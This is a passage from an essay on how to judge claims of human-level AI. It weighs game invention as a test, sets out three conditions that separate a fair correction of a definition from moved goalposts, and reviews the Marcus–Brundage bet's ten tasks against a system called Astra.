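Someone might also object that learning a game is much easier than inventing a good one. Go's inventors found a few simple rules that have kept people interested for more than two thousand years. A comparable test for a machine would be to invent a game that people found as deep and beautiful as Go. A language model wrote the hundred playable games in AI GameStore, but it worked from games that people had already designed.

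Goertzel has a similar complaint about Astra. He told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. But if a machine could do everything Goertzel can, most of us would say it had reached the human level. And hardly anyone has invented a game that people still play a century later, so requiring that for human-level intelligence would exclude almost all humans.

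### Correcting a definition or avoiding a concession

People who raise these objections can be accused of adding a new requirement whenever a machine meets the old one. Forrester makes this accusation, saying that independent critics keep moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. But some new requirements are justified. For example, people were right to stop treating chess as proof of general intelligence once they saw how Deep Blue played it.

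We can usually tell a correction from an excuse by asking whether the requirement meets three conditions:

- **Somebody stated it before the result.** Otherwise they may have chosen it because this particular machine fails it.
- **Ordinary people meet it.** Otherwise it is a requirement for something above the human level.
- **It predicts performance elsewhere.** A system that fails it should also do worse at other things that require intelligence. Otherwise it is just one more task.

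Lasting learning fits this rule well. Hendrycks and colleagues made memory storage a tenth of their definition in 2025, and Wang required a system to keep learning in 2019. Almost everyone meets the requirement except people with severe memory disorders, who also struggle with most jobs. This suggests that lasting learning predicts humans' performance on other tasks. There is less evidence for machines, so the third condition is only likely to hold. Researchers would need to check whether models that retain more of what they learn do better at work that takes weeks, though it would be surprising if they didn't.

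Inventing a game as good as Go is a poor test of human-level intelligence. It arguably meets the first condition, because the Lovelace Test, which also requires originality, is decades old. But ordinary people can't invent such a game, and nobody knows whether being able to do so predicts anything else. It would be a reasonable test for a machine that was supposed to match the most creative people in history.

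The first condition can be hard to apply. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, says the organisation made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". But Semafor reported in April that the test was supposed to warn people when AGI arrived. Although a warning isn't a proof, people who had read only that report could reasonably feel that ARC Prize had changed its position. A requirement can also be right even if nobody thought of it in time, so failing the first condition makes it suspect without refuting it, and the other two conditions then matter more.

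Marcus's demand for robustness meets the first condition. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus said in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI had originally meant robust, flexible competence and the ability to transfer knowledge to new situations, rather than success on a fixed set of tasks. But Marcus has also agreed to judge progress by a fixed set of tasks.

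### Ten tasks chosen in 2024

A bet is a good way to stop either side from changing the terms. In August 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded one about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Marcus made a broader bet at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they chose and their agreement that a panel of judges would decide how many AI could do by the end of 2027. If AI can do eight or more, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even.

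The right-hand column below is a rough estimate of who could do each task.

| Task, in brief | People who could do it |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Most adults |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about it | Most adults |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Many adults |
| Write short biographies without making things up | Many educated adults |
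| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Lawyers |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Very few programmers |
| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check | Very few specialists |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | A handful of people |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | A handful of people |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | A handful of people |

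Both men settled on the list long before Astra existed, which is a great merit in a definition of human-level intelligence. Forrester accuses Marcus of switching to it after helping to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but the bet came before that definition. Forrester is more convincing in saying that several of the tasks go beyond AGI. A machine must do eight of the ten tasks, and only seven can be done without prize-level talent, so it must do at least one of the other three: write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. No well-educated adult could do eight of the tasks, although Roytburg presents them as things that such an adult can do.

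The bet is also too lenient in referring to "AI systems" doing the tasks, which seems to let Brundage win with eight separate specialists. We would learn a lot from such a result about AI's usefulness, but little about whether any one machine was general.

On the day Astra launched, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He had said in August that he would be surprised if Astra managed five. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". However, he described a trial of GPT-5.6, not Astra, in which the model needed three hours of supervision to move his music playlists. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that was in January 2025.

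Marcus is a party to the bet, so his count isn't final. Astra has made two of the tasks look closer to being done. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task, but "almost any" game would include fast ones, and Astra has no published results on those. The other task is converting proofs. Davis thought in August that this was not close to being solved. A month later OpenAI said that Astra had helped to formalise the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but the task covers any proof in the literature, and one proof is far short of that. Even if the judges accepted both tasks as done, Brundage would need six more by the end of 2027, including at least one at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel.
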